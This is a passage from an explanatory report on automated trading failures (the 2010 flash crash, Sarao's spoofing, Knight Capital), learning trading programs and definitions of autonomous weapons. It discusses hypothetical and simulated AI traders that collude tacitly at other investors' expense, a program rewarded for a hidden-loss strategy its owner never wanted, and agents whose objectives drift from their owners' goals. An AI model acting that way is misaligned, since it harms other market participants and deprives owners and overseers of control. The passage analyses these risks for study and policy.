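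5. Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level, and these now met hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.
6. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had been before the drop, and most securities had returned to sensible prices.

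The regulators didn't name the seller, but officials confirmed that it was Waddell & Reed (Los Angeles Times, 2010). According to the same article, the Dow Jones index fell more than 600 points within fifteen minutes. It closed 347 points down on the day.

### Selling by volume

The program judged how busy the market was by trading volume, which was a weakness because volume counts every resale. In a hypothetical market that trades 10,000 contracts a minute, a program told to sell 9 per cent of volume sells 900 a minute. Investors who mean to keep the contracts buy all 900. Fast traders then start buying contracts and, as the price slips, reselling them to each other within seconds. If these resales raise volume to 50,000, the program sells 4,500 contracts in the next minute, though no new buyers have arrived. The investors still buy 900, and the other 3,600 go to traders who want to resell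 them quickly, which raises volume again.

An order for 75,000 contracts takes 83 minutes at the first pace and less than 17 at the second. The real program sold its 35,000 contracts in about 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, a rate between those two.

Both the exchange, CME, and the seller, Waddell & Reed, denied that this order had caused the crash. In a reply reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME said that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the order was running. It added that the market had turned pessimistic well before the order, which was a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. Waddell & Reed said in a statement that appeared in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily.

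The percentages are a poor defence of the program, because its own setting kept its share of volume near 9 per cent however much harm the selling did. Share of volume is also a poor measure of demand from buyers if much of the volume is resale. It is better to compare the size of the order with the number of contracts that anyone was prepared to hold, which the trading records show.

### What the fast traders did

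Kirilenko and colleagues used the log of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with account identifiers. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that traded through the day without building up a position. One test required an account's closing holdings, averaged over the three days before the crash, to be no more than 5 per cent of its trading. They called the 16 busiest of these accounts high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, market makers. They based the labels only on those three days, so an account's behaviour in the crash couldn't affect its group.

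On 6 May those 16 accounts did about 29 per cent of all trading, or well over a million contracts. Yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts at a time, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Traders who could offset their purchases in other markets bought most of the excess. The 16 accounts and the market makers, who usually buy from sellers and hold the contracts until the next buyer arrives, could hold only about a fifth of it.

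The high-frequency traders and the market makers both bought while the price fell. Shortly before the five-second pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. The market makers kept their contracts until after the pause.

In any given second on the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, often a moment ahead of everyone else. The study's main finding is that this pattern stayed the same during the crash, although the relation between the market makers' trading and prices changed. This goes against the *Los Angeles Times* description of computerised traders who "panicked and stopped trading", at least for the fastest programs in the E-mini. But by trading as usual, those programs added sales to a market that was already short of buyers.

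It is less clear how much this was to blame for the crash, and the researchers' wording changed between versions of the study. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), an early draft, concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. In the 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "contributed" to it. The published version reports that their trading pattern did not change during the crash, but draws no causal conclusion from this because prices and holdings influence each other.

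The log contains only completed trades, so it can't show who cancelled buy orders as the price fell. It also covers only futures, not the shares that traded at the strangest prices. The study doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, because the regulators based part of that account on the study's first draft and the researchers had worked for the CFTC.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that a breakdown of arbitrage turned a big sale into a crash. If nobody is trading between markets to close price gaps, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers in that market. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, they found that prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. They call this evidence suggestive.

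*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares the price falls in five crashes with those a model predicts from the amount sold. The temporary fall was larger than predicted in 2010 and in a flash crash of 1987, but smaller than predicted in 1929, when people sold more slowly. The speed of the selling therefore probably caused much of the fall in 2010. This also fits an observation in the science magazine Nautilus that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without problems.

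### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport, with spoofing. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel. Other traders see many sell orders in the order book, expect the price to fall, and sell. The spoofer then profits from the price movement.

Sarao settled with the CFTC in 2016 and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The CFTC summarised the court's order in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His program usually kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market so that hardly anybody could accept them. On 6 May it ran for over four hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but only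 81 contracts traded. Before he cancelled them, the orders totalled $170 million to $200 million or more and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the book. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

Experts disagreed about whether that imbalance caused the crash. Terence Hendershott, a Berkeley finance professor whose statement the CFTC filed in the case, thought the program had contributed to the conditions before the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that he could have foreseen it. Joseph Grundfest was a former SEC commissioner, and the study examined that day's trading down to the millisecond, according to Fortune (2016). A finance professor named Pirrong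 thought it "metaphysically impossible to prove" that any one trader had caused the crash, because so many were active that day, according to FindKnowDo's *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"*.

Pirrong's standard is probably too strict, since it would also rule out blaming Waddell & Reed. A more concrete problem with blaming Sarao is that he cancelled his orders at 2:40 New York time, but the E-mini kept falling until 2:45:28. Traders he had scared off might have stayed away for those five minutes. His confession doesn't settle the question either, because he knew what he had intended but had no special knowledge of how the rest of the market would have behaved without his orders. The evidence supports the view that he contributed, by an unknown amount, to the fall of a market that was already lopsided, which is roughly what he admitted.

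### Knight Capital, August 2012

The second failure came from a fault inside one firm, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC described what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

One of Knight's systems split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped the function once the exchanges had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter elsewhere and didn't test Power Peg again.

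In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on-off signal to start the new function. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server with the signal set to "yes". Power Peg started and, without its counter, kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. Within 45 minutes Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

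Knight had chances to stop this. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled", but the firm hadn't set them up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then ran Power Peg too. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

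In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and some got better ones.

The Knight failure and the 2010 flash crash are easy to confuse. Literary Hub's *Autonomous Everything*, an extract from a 2018 book by the security expert Bruce Schneier, says that high-speed trading systems caused the 2010 crash and that it "ended up bankrupting the company that caused the problem". The crash didn't bankrupt Waddell & Reed. Schneier probably had Knight in mind, but Knight didn't go bankrupt either. It ran short of capital, and its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013. Gary Marcus's warning about small, costly bugs also describes Knight. Nobody has found a bug behind the 2010 crash, and the program that sold the E-minis followed its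 users' instructions exactly.

### Halts, price bands and pre-trade checks

A check for faulty orders would not have stopped the Waddell & Reed order, because it was valid.

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically after a sharp price move. In 2010 the E-mini's circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds when the next trades would have moved the price more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through, and the market then reopened with an auction. Five seconds is a long time for a trading program and enough for buyers to place new orders. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally that followed.

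The exchange was crediting its own mechanism, but the timing supports its claim. The E-mini had been falling for minutes and began to recover within moments of the pause, while many shares, which had no such pause, kept falling. However, the largest fund that tracks the same index recovered shortly after the E-mini without a pause of its own, perhaps because arbitrageurs kept the two prices in line. This was also a single pause, so nobody can say what the price would have done without it.

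Regulators soon extended the idea to individual shares. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010, for the Associated Press) describes a trial rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. About 30 of those shares had fallen that fast on 6 May, so the rule would have paused trading in them, though it might not have ended the crash.

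Under price bands, the exchange refuses any trade too far from the recent price but still allows trading within the band. A 10 per cent band would have blocked the trades at 60 per cent off and protected small investors whose stop-loss orders sold sound shares for next to nothing, but it wouldn't have brought in more buyers. CME proposed a narrower fix for the same problem, a ban on "stub quotes", which are token offers at prices, such as a penny, at which nobody expects to trade.

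Knight needed a check on its orders before they reached the market, and a rule already required one. The SEC had adopted the rule in November 2010, and from July 2011 brokers had to block orders that were erroneous, duplicated or beyond the firm's capital limits. Knight's staff had reviewed their systems and concluded that they complied. In the SEC's view, having a second technician check the eight servers could have prevented the incident. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The episode is evidence that a check that exists only on paper does not prevent errors, but it does not show how well a working check performs. A market-wide halt would have been a poor substitute, since faulty orders can push a share up 10 per cent over 45 minutes without moving it 10 per cent in any five minutes.

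Sudden crashes continued in other markets. In October 2014 the price of American government bonds shot up and fell back, a flash crash in reverse. The pound had a flash crash on 7 October 2016, which the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, called a new data point in a series. INSEAD Knowledge counts several more in 2019. These events happened outside the stock market, so they don't show that its safeguards failed. But banks and dealers trade currencies in many places at once, so halting trading on one exchange may send sellers to another or leave traders there without a price to go by.

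### Cheaper trading

Automated trading can make ordinary trades cheaper for customers. A dealer who offers to buy at 10.00 and sell at 10.04 earns four cents when one customer sells and another buys. Part of this compensates the dealer for the risk that news arrives and a faster trader accepts the old price before the dealer can change it. A program that changes its prices in milliseconds runs less of that risk, and its owner doesn't have to pay a dealer's salary. It can therefore offer to buy at 10.01 and sell at 10.02 and still make money, and competition pushes others to do the same. These small savings on every ordinary day may well outweigh the harm from one afternoon's crash.

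Even in its order against Knight, the SEC acknowledged that automation had brought investors faster trades and "some decreased costs", though it gave no figures. Some of the saving goes to the fastest firms. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices rose in the next second and stayed higher for the following twenty. This is consistent with high-frequency traders buying from slower traders who had not yet updated their offers. A slow market maker who keeps losing money this way has to charge everyone more.

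### What fixed rules can do

A Harvard workshop on AI in February 2016 discussed flash crashes alongside autonomous weapons and human-level AI. According to Bates's *Computers Gone Wild*, the participants called the crashes "largely unexplained" and saw finance as a good guide to the problems AI would bring elsewhere. The 2010 crash is better understood than that. Investigators know the sell order, the trading volumes and the state of the order book, and the remaining dispute is over how much each cause contributed.

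The comparison with AI also needs care, because the programs at the centre of these events didn't learn anything. Waddell & Reed's program applied one rule about volume. Sarao's kept its orders a set distance from the market price, and Knight's repeated an instruction that the firm should have deleted years earlier. The programs behind the 16 high-frequency accounts are private, and the trading log doesn't show whether any of them had learned from data.

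These crashes are good evidence for Marcus's claim that mediocre programs can do serious damage. They don't support James Barrat's scenario, in which trading programs grow into a general mind. A slightly cleverer program might even have helped in 2010, because a limit on price would have slowed the selling. The lesson about speed and missing checks does apply to AI. The people who could have stopped the orders either didn't know what was happening or, at Knight, made it worse. Investigators of the Knight failure could trace the fault to one function and to the year when somebody moved its counter, which is much harder with a trading system that has learned its rule from examples.

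## Trading systems that learn

A firm can also let a trading program work out its own rule from the profits and losses that follow its orders. Economists and regulators have three worries about such programs. The programs might learn to compete less aggressively with each other, so that they all earn more at other investors' expense. They might react alike to the same news and all sell at once. Or they might pursue something their owners never wanted. Evidence for one of these problems is rarely evidence for another, though press reports tend to conflate them. For example, programs could learn to compete less in a calm market, where there is no rush to sell, and a simultaneous sell-off could happen even if every program did what its owner asked.

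### How two programs can learn not to compete

Economists often study the first worry with Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. It starts from an equation for the trader's problem, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, write in roughly this form:

V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρ · E[V(s′) | s, x] }

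Here s is the situation, such as the last price, and x is the order the trader chooses. The value V of a situation is the most the trader can expect from it: the profit u now, plus the value of the next situation, s′. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, makes later profit count for less. A trader who knew how the market worked could solve this directly. A Q-learning program doesn't know, so it keeps a table with an estimate, Q, for every pair of situation and order, and corrects one entry after each trade:

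Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α · [u + ρ · max Q(s′, x′) − Q(s, x)]

The term in square brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the trade's value and the earlier estimate in the table. The program multiplies this difference by the learning rate α and adds the result to the entry. It usually picks the order with the highest entry, but occasionally tries another at random.

Suppose two such programs, A and B, both have information that a share is worth more than its price. In each round, each program places a small or a large buy order. Small orders attract little notice, so the price stays low. A large order makes the price jump for both programs. The profits in this table are invented, and A's are listed first.

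| | B buys small | B buys big |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys small** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A buys big** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

In a single round, buying big earns more whatever the other program does, so both buy big and earn 4. Over many rounds this can change, provided each table records whether the price jumped in the round before. Suppose both programs have learned to buy small after a calm round and big after a jump, and ρ is 0.9. Buying small forever is worth 6 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.9² × 6 + ... = 60. After a jump both keep buying big, which is worth 40. A program that buys big after a calm round therefore gets 8 now and 0.9 × 40 later, or 44 in all, which is less than the 60 from buying small. If its table still has 50 for that move and α is 0.1, the update gives 50 + 0.1 × (44 − 50) = 49.4, and further tries bring the entry closer to 44. After a jump, buying big is better, because it is worth 40 and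 buying small is worth 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 38.

The programs have not exchanged messages, and neither has a table entry for "the other trader". Each just has numbers that link big orders in calm markets to bad rounds.

The arithmetic proves only that restraint can last once it has begun. Two programs that start with blank tables might instead settle into buying big every time, which is equally stable. Finding out which happens requires running the programs.

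### Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations

Dou and colleagues, finance professors at the University of Pennsylvania and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, first worked out in theory how informed speculators might collude, then replaced the speculators with learning programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the study at a workshop, describes the set-up as an endlessly repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. In Kyle's game, some traders know something about what an asset is worth, while others, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. Informed traders give away what they know when they place large orders, so they do better by trading cautiously. Competition makes them less cautious, because each wants to profit before the others do.

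The programs ended up with profits above the competitive level, and Dou and colleagues found two ways in which this happened.

One is the price-trigger strategy, as in the example with A and B. The programs trade cautiously until the price suggests that somebody has traded aggressively. Then they all trade aggressively for a time, which cancels the gain from doing so first. This strategy appeared when there was little noise trading and many of the other investors were "information-insensitive", meaning they didn't adjust to the information in prices and orders. With a lot of noise, the programs can't tell from a jump in the price what the others did. And if everyone else quickly learned what the informed traders knew, there would be little extra profit to share.

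The second effect is over-pruning, which is closer to a shared mistake. A program that overrates an order size tries it again and corrects its estimate, but a program that underrates one, perhaps after a run of bad luck, stops using it and so never learns that the estimate was wrong. Profits on large orders vary more, so bad luck is more likely to make a program abandon them. If all the programs learn this way, they all drift towards small orders and earn collusive profits, although none of them is watching or punishing the others. In an earlier version of the study, this effect persisted even where prices were efficient, and the researchers blamed the damage to the market on both artificial intelligence and "stupidity".

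So within the simulations, a noisy market doesn't get rid of the extra profit. It removes the clever cause and leaves the stupid one.

The result looks weaker with many traders. If ten programs shared the 12 that A and B earn together by buying small, each would get 1.2, while the first one to buy big could still take several times as much. Over-pruning doesn't depend on punishment, so it might persist in a larger group, but only if nearly everyone has the same bias. A single rival with the same information and a better method of learning could place the big orders that the others had given up, and real firms have a strong incentive to look for such a method.

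Learning speed is a further problem, because the results describe programs whose learning has already stabilised, in a game whose rules never change. A table with 30 price levels and 15 order sizes has 450 entries. If a program had to try each one a thousand times, it would need almost 1,800 years at one trade a day, or about 19 trading days at one trade a second. Collusion of this kind is therefore far more plausible among very fast traders than among funds that act on quarterly earnings, unless a firm trains its program on a simulated market first. In that case, the program has learned to collude with simulated rivals, and real ones may behave differently.

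In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objected to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say at the outset that there is none. This is fair as a point about language or guilt, but it doesn't affect the economic claim, since less informative prices and less liquid markets are bad for other investors whatever the cause is called. The lack of an agreement may even make the problem harder to deal with, because a prosecutor looking for one would find nothing. The researchers, quoted in the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, say the programs can profit "even without explicit coordination that violates antitrust regulations".

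All of this evidence comes from simulations. Programs that set shop prices rather than trade shares have produced similar results. A group led by Emilio Calvano reported in 2020 that Q-learning programs reliably learn to collude on prices, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found the same for language models. These findings make it less likely that the trading result is a quirk of one model, but they also come from simulated markets.

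### Would they all sell at once?

The argument that trading systems will move together, or herd, depends on three conditions. Many investors must rely on the same few models or the same data, those models must respond alike to the same news, and the resulting sell orders must be large compared with what other people are willing to buy.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, gives some support to the fear about automated trading. It warns that AI is tying financial firms together through "common technologies and providers". But firms that share a provider don't necessarily make the same trades, because two funds can use one company's model with different data, instructions and clients.

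The second premise can be tested. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gave two kinds of AI investor the same problem. One kind used Q-learning, and the other consisted of large language models, which reasoned about the decision in words. The language models were real, but the fund and its money were imaginary, so the study's evidence about markets comes from a simulation.

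The investors held shares in a mutual fund and had to decide whether to redeem them, which means asking for their money back, before the fund's investment matured. The danger in such a fund is that those who leave can impose costs on those who stay. Say ten investors have 100 each in a fund that can raise cash quickly only by selling its assets at 80 per cent of their value. If one leaves, the fund sells assets worth 125 to pay him, and the other nine are left with about 97 each. If five leave, it sells assets worth 625, and the rest have 75 each. Suppose the remaining money then grows by a tenth. Staying beats leaving in the first case, with about 107 against 100, and loses in the second, with 82.5. Each investor's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. (These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the ECB study.)

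Anand and colleagues compared the two kinds of AI with what economic theory predicts for rational investors, under different conditions.

| Condition | Theory | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees how healthy the fund is; no default risk | all leave a weak fund and stay in a strong one; in between, either all leave or all stay | all switch at one sharp threshold | follow theory for weak and strong funds; split in between |
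| The investment may default | no change, as only the average return matters | leave far too often, even when the fund is strong | close to theory |
| Each sees only a private, imprecise signal of the fund's health | each leaves if the signal is below a cut-off | some keep leaving when staying would be better for all | close to theory |

The Q-learning investors' flight from a strong fund has the same cause as over-pruning. Anand and colleagues call it the "hot stove effect", after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids even cold stoves. Suppose leaving always pays 100, while staying pays 130 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, an average of 117. A program has correctly learned the 117 when a default occurs. With a learning rate of 0.2, and no later rounds to consider, its estimate for staying falls to 117 + 0.2 × (0 − 117) = 93.6. Leaving now looks better, so the program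 leaves and learns nothing new about staying. It can correct its estimate only if it stays again as a random experiment. In a fund with many such investors, some leave because of a past default, which makes staying worse for the others, so they learn to leave as well.

The language models had the opposite weakness. Where theory allows either outcome, models given identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and some left while others stayed. This counts against the simplest version of the herding fear, in which investors using the same model all make the same decision. But a fund can still get into trouble when half its investors leave, and nobody could predict which half would. Oddly, the models agreed more when they had less information. Given slightly different private signals, they converged on a common belief about the others and acted much as theory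 predicts.

One possible objection is that the language models were reproducing solutions from economics textbooks in their training data. Anand and colleagues reply that a model doing this would not have produced the split. Their reply works well for the split, but less well for the two conditions in which the models matched the theory, since recall would have produced much the same results there.

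The study is also limited as evidence for the popular fear because it compares Q-learning investors with theory rather than with people, who sometimes panic too. It can show that a Q-learning investor leaves a sound fund too readily, but not that a human investor would have been calmer.

Other researchers have tested language models in simulations that are more like a real market. Lopez-Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market for them, partly to find out whether they could stand in for human traders in experiments. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched a larger effort, *Project Logos* (2026), in which language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project aims, among other things, to compare the agents with traders that follow fixed rules, find out what makes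 agents move together, and test ways to prevent it. The comparison with fixed rules is especially useful because fixed-rule programs were enough for the flash crash of 2010. If language models herd less than those programs do, replacing the programs with language models might make markets safer.

No simulation can settle the third premise, the size of the orders, because that depends on how much money firms actually hand over to such systems.

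### Goals that nobody set

The third worry most resembles a film plot. It assumes that a trading system can choose its own methods, that it ends up with a different goal from its owner's, and that the owner doesn't notice in time.

A firm can easily give a trading program the wrong goal when it chooses what to reward. Suppose it rewards the program for each month's profit, and the program finds a trade that earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the other day. Over a hundred days the firm loses 101, but most months look excellent, so the firm usually rewards a strategy it doesn't want. Checking the accounts daily may not protect the firm, because they would show steady gains until the large loss. The problem can therefore arise even in finance, where the goal is profit, which is easier to count than kindness or honesty.

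Language models complicate the problem. Lopez-Lira notes that their trading has "no clear rules or objective function", meaning that the code contains no formula for what the system should maximise. The owner describes the goal in ordinary words, and the model has to interpret them. An instruction to "avoid unnecessary risk" could mean many things. But a compliance officer can read such an instruction, unlike a Q-learning table.

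Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this worry in June 2026 at an ECB conference in Sintra. In her speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives "drift from original goals or public policy objectives". These are two different problems. An agent that drifts from its original goal has failed its owner. An agent that sells early in a panic may do exactly what its owner wants and still hurt everyone else, so making it more obedient would not help. The same is true of colluding programs, because their owners want the extra profit. The Q-learning investors who flee a sound fund have a third problem, since they have the right goal but make wrong estimates.

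Of the three claims about trading, the one about drift still relies most on argument. Breeden cited general research by the UK's AI Security Institute on misaligned models rather than anything that had happened in a market. The November *Financial Stability Report* says that "recent incidents" have shown how hard agents are to control, individually and in groups, but it applies this mainly to cyberattacks and breakdowns.

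### What firms use now

The field record consists mostly of surveys. On 26 October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of AI in British finance. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86 per cent of 196 firms used AI, and 80 per cent of the 105 that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the figures for agents with more freedom:

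- 46 per cent of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions.
- 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy".
- 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy.

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The survey covers all of finance, so the agents it counts may well be sorting insurance claims rather than trading. Its results also describe only the firms that took part, not the whole industry. Still, they make the scenario of markets full of independent AI traders look premature.

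Breeden likewise said in her speech that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though "that could change quickly". Lopez-Lira's slides mention an exception, a portfolio run on strategies from a language model, with 50 million under management. That figure is his own, and it is tiny by stock market standards. By contrast, Anand and colleagues say reinforcement learning is already common in algorithmic trading. Firms keep their methods secret, so an outsider can't easily tell how many of the fast programs in today's markets learn this way.

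British officials now express more worry about what AI could do to markets, but their account of the present has mostly stayed the same. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the committee as a whole still judged the use of agents in the financial system's most important functions to be limited, but it added that trouble could arise even if every agent worked as intended (Business Quarter).

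In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm. Breeden rejected this in a letter in April, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that she cited the Bank's simulations of herding. Both sides have a point, because simulating a danger in advance is more than waiting but doesn't restrain any firm.

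### A market-wide off switch

In the same Sintra speech, Breeden asked whether markets need an emergency brake that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" when malfunctioning AI sets off a crash. Computer Weekly reported the idea under the headline *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden raised it as a question for the simulation work to explore, and it isn't yet a proposal with specific rules.

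Exchanges already halt trading after sharp price moves, whoever causes them. A switch to turn off AI traders would add to this protection only if it could act before the price moved that far, or across markets that no single exchange controls. To use it that way, an official would have to recognise a faulty model from its orders while it was trading. That would be hard, since even Knight Capital's own engineers misjudged which of their servers was at fault. Switching off only the AI traders also has a drawback, because some of them would be buying.

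A switch would also do little about the dangers in the simulations. Collusion causes no crash that could trigger it. The investors in the ECB study withdraw money from a fund, which they can do while the stock exchange is closed. The remedy for those withdrawals would have to come from the fund's own rules, such as an exit charge that covers the cost to the remaining investors, or from a learning method that occasionally retries options that earlier turned out badly.

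## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and the case for and against a ban

Governments that want to restrict autonomous weapons need a rule for telling them apart from other weapons, and after more than a decade of talks they still disagree about parts of it. An autonomous weapon picks its own targets. As the Turkish news site Anews explained in November 2026, the definition depends on the weapon's function rather than its looks, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

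### Three definitions

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage [attack] targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only what an operator has selected, which may be a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular column of enemy tanks on a bridge. An officer who sends a drone to attack any tank in a valley, or any tank of a certain model, has not selected a specific enough target.

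The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or weight. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", for instance the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. So the user doesn't choose, and probably won't know, exactly who or what will set it off, or when and where.

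A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on a third definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defines the weapon as a combination of parts that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if somebody uses it only to damage objects. The group left open whether to exclude certain types later.

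Wording the definition took a lot of work. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that delegates discussed a revised definition on a Thursday in September 2025 and a new proposal from the ICRC by the Friday. A month later, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still counted the definition among the main disagreements. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) called the group's latest version workable and warned against narrowing it.

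### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to five systems. The experts' draft names no weapons, so the last column follows from its wording alone.

| System | Department of Defense | ICRC | GGE on LAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | outside the directive | autonomous | unclear |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | autonomous, operator-supervised | autonomous | autonomous |
| Loitering munition that finds its own targets | autonomous | autonomous | autonomous |
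| Drone that steers itself only in the last seconds | semi-autonomous | not autonomous | not autonomous |
| Lavender | not a weapon | decision support, not autonomous | not autonomous while people select the targets |

A land mine contains no computer, but it fits the ICRC's definition because a person arms it and then anyone's weight on the pressure plate sets it off. The ICRC calls mines unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes them. Under the experts' draft, whether a mine counts depends on whether a pressure plate can "identify" anything.

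A ship's missile defence system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down, often while a sailor who can stop the system watches. All three definitions cover such systems, though hardly anyone wants to ban them. The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before use, but it exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks and shoot at objects rather than people.

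A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. Not all loitering munitions are autonomous, since some leave the choice of target to an operator who watches through a camera. Others select targets themselves, such as Israel's Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars as early as the 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls the Harpy arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

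A drone that steers itself in the final stage of its flight is easiest to classify when the operator has already picked out one truck. The software keeps the drone on that truck even if the radio link fails, so it is navigating rather than selecting a target. Classification is harder when the target is a group. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent to destroy a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives and the drones search the area for single tanks, it's unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected.

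The Department of Defense counts a homing missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely only the selected target is in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile would behave like an autonomous weapon if a crew fired it into a crowded strait. The classification depends partly on how people use a weapon, so an inspector couldn't always determine it by taking the weapon apart.

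Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly proposed people in Gaza as targets for officers to approve. It falls outside all three definitions because it doesn't fire weapons and a person decides whether to act on its suggestions. If somebody connected it to a weapon that attacked everyone it listed, the combination would fit the experts' draft. But the definitions depend only on whether a person intervenes, not on how well. An officer who might reject most names given a whole day for each may approve nearly all of them given a few seconds. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automation bias, and the experts' draft calls for states to reduce it in autonomous weapons. A ban based on any of the three definitions would leave Lavender legal, even if its mistakes killed as many people as those of an autonomous weapon.

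### What human control means

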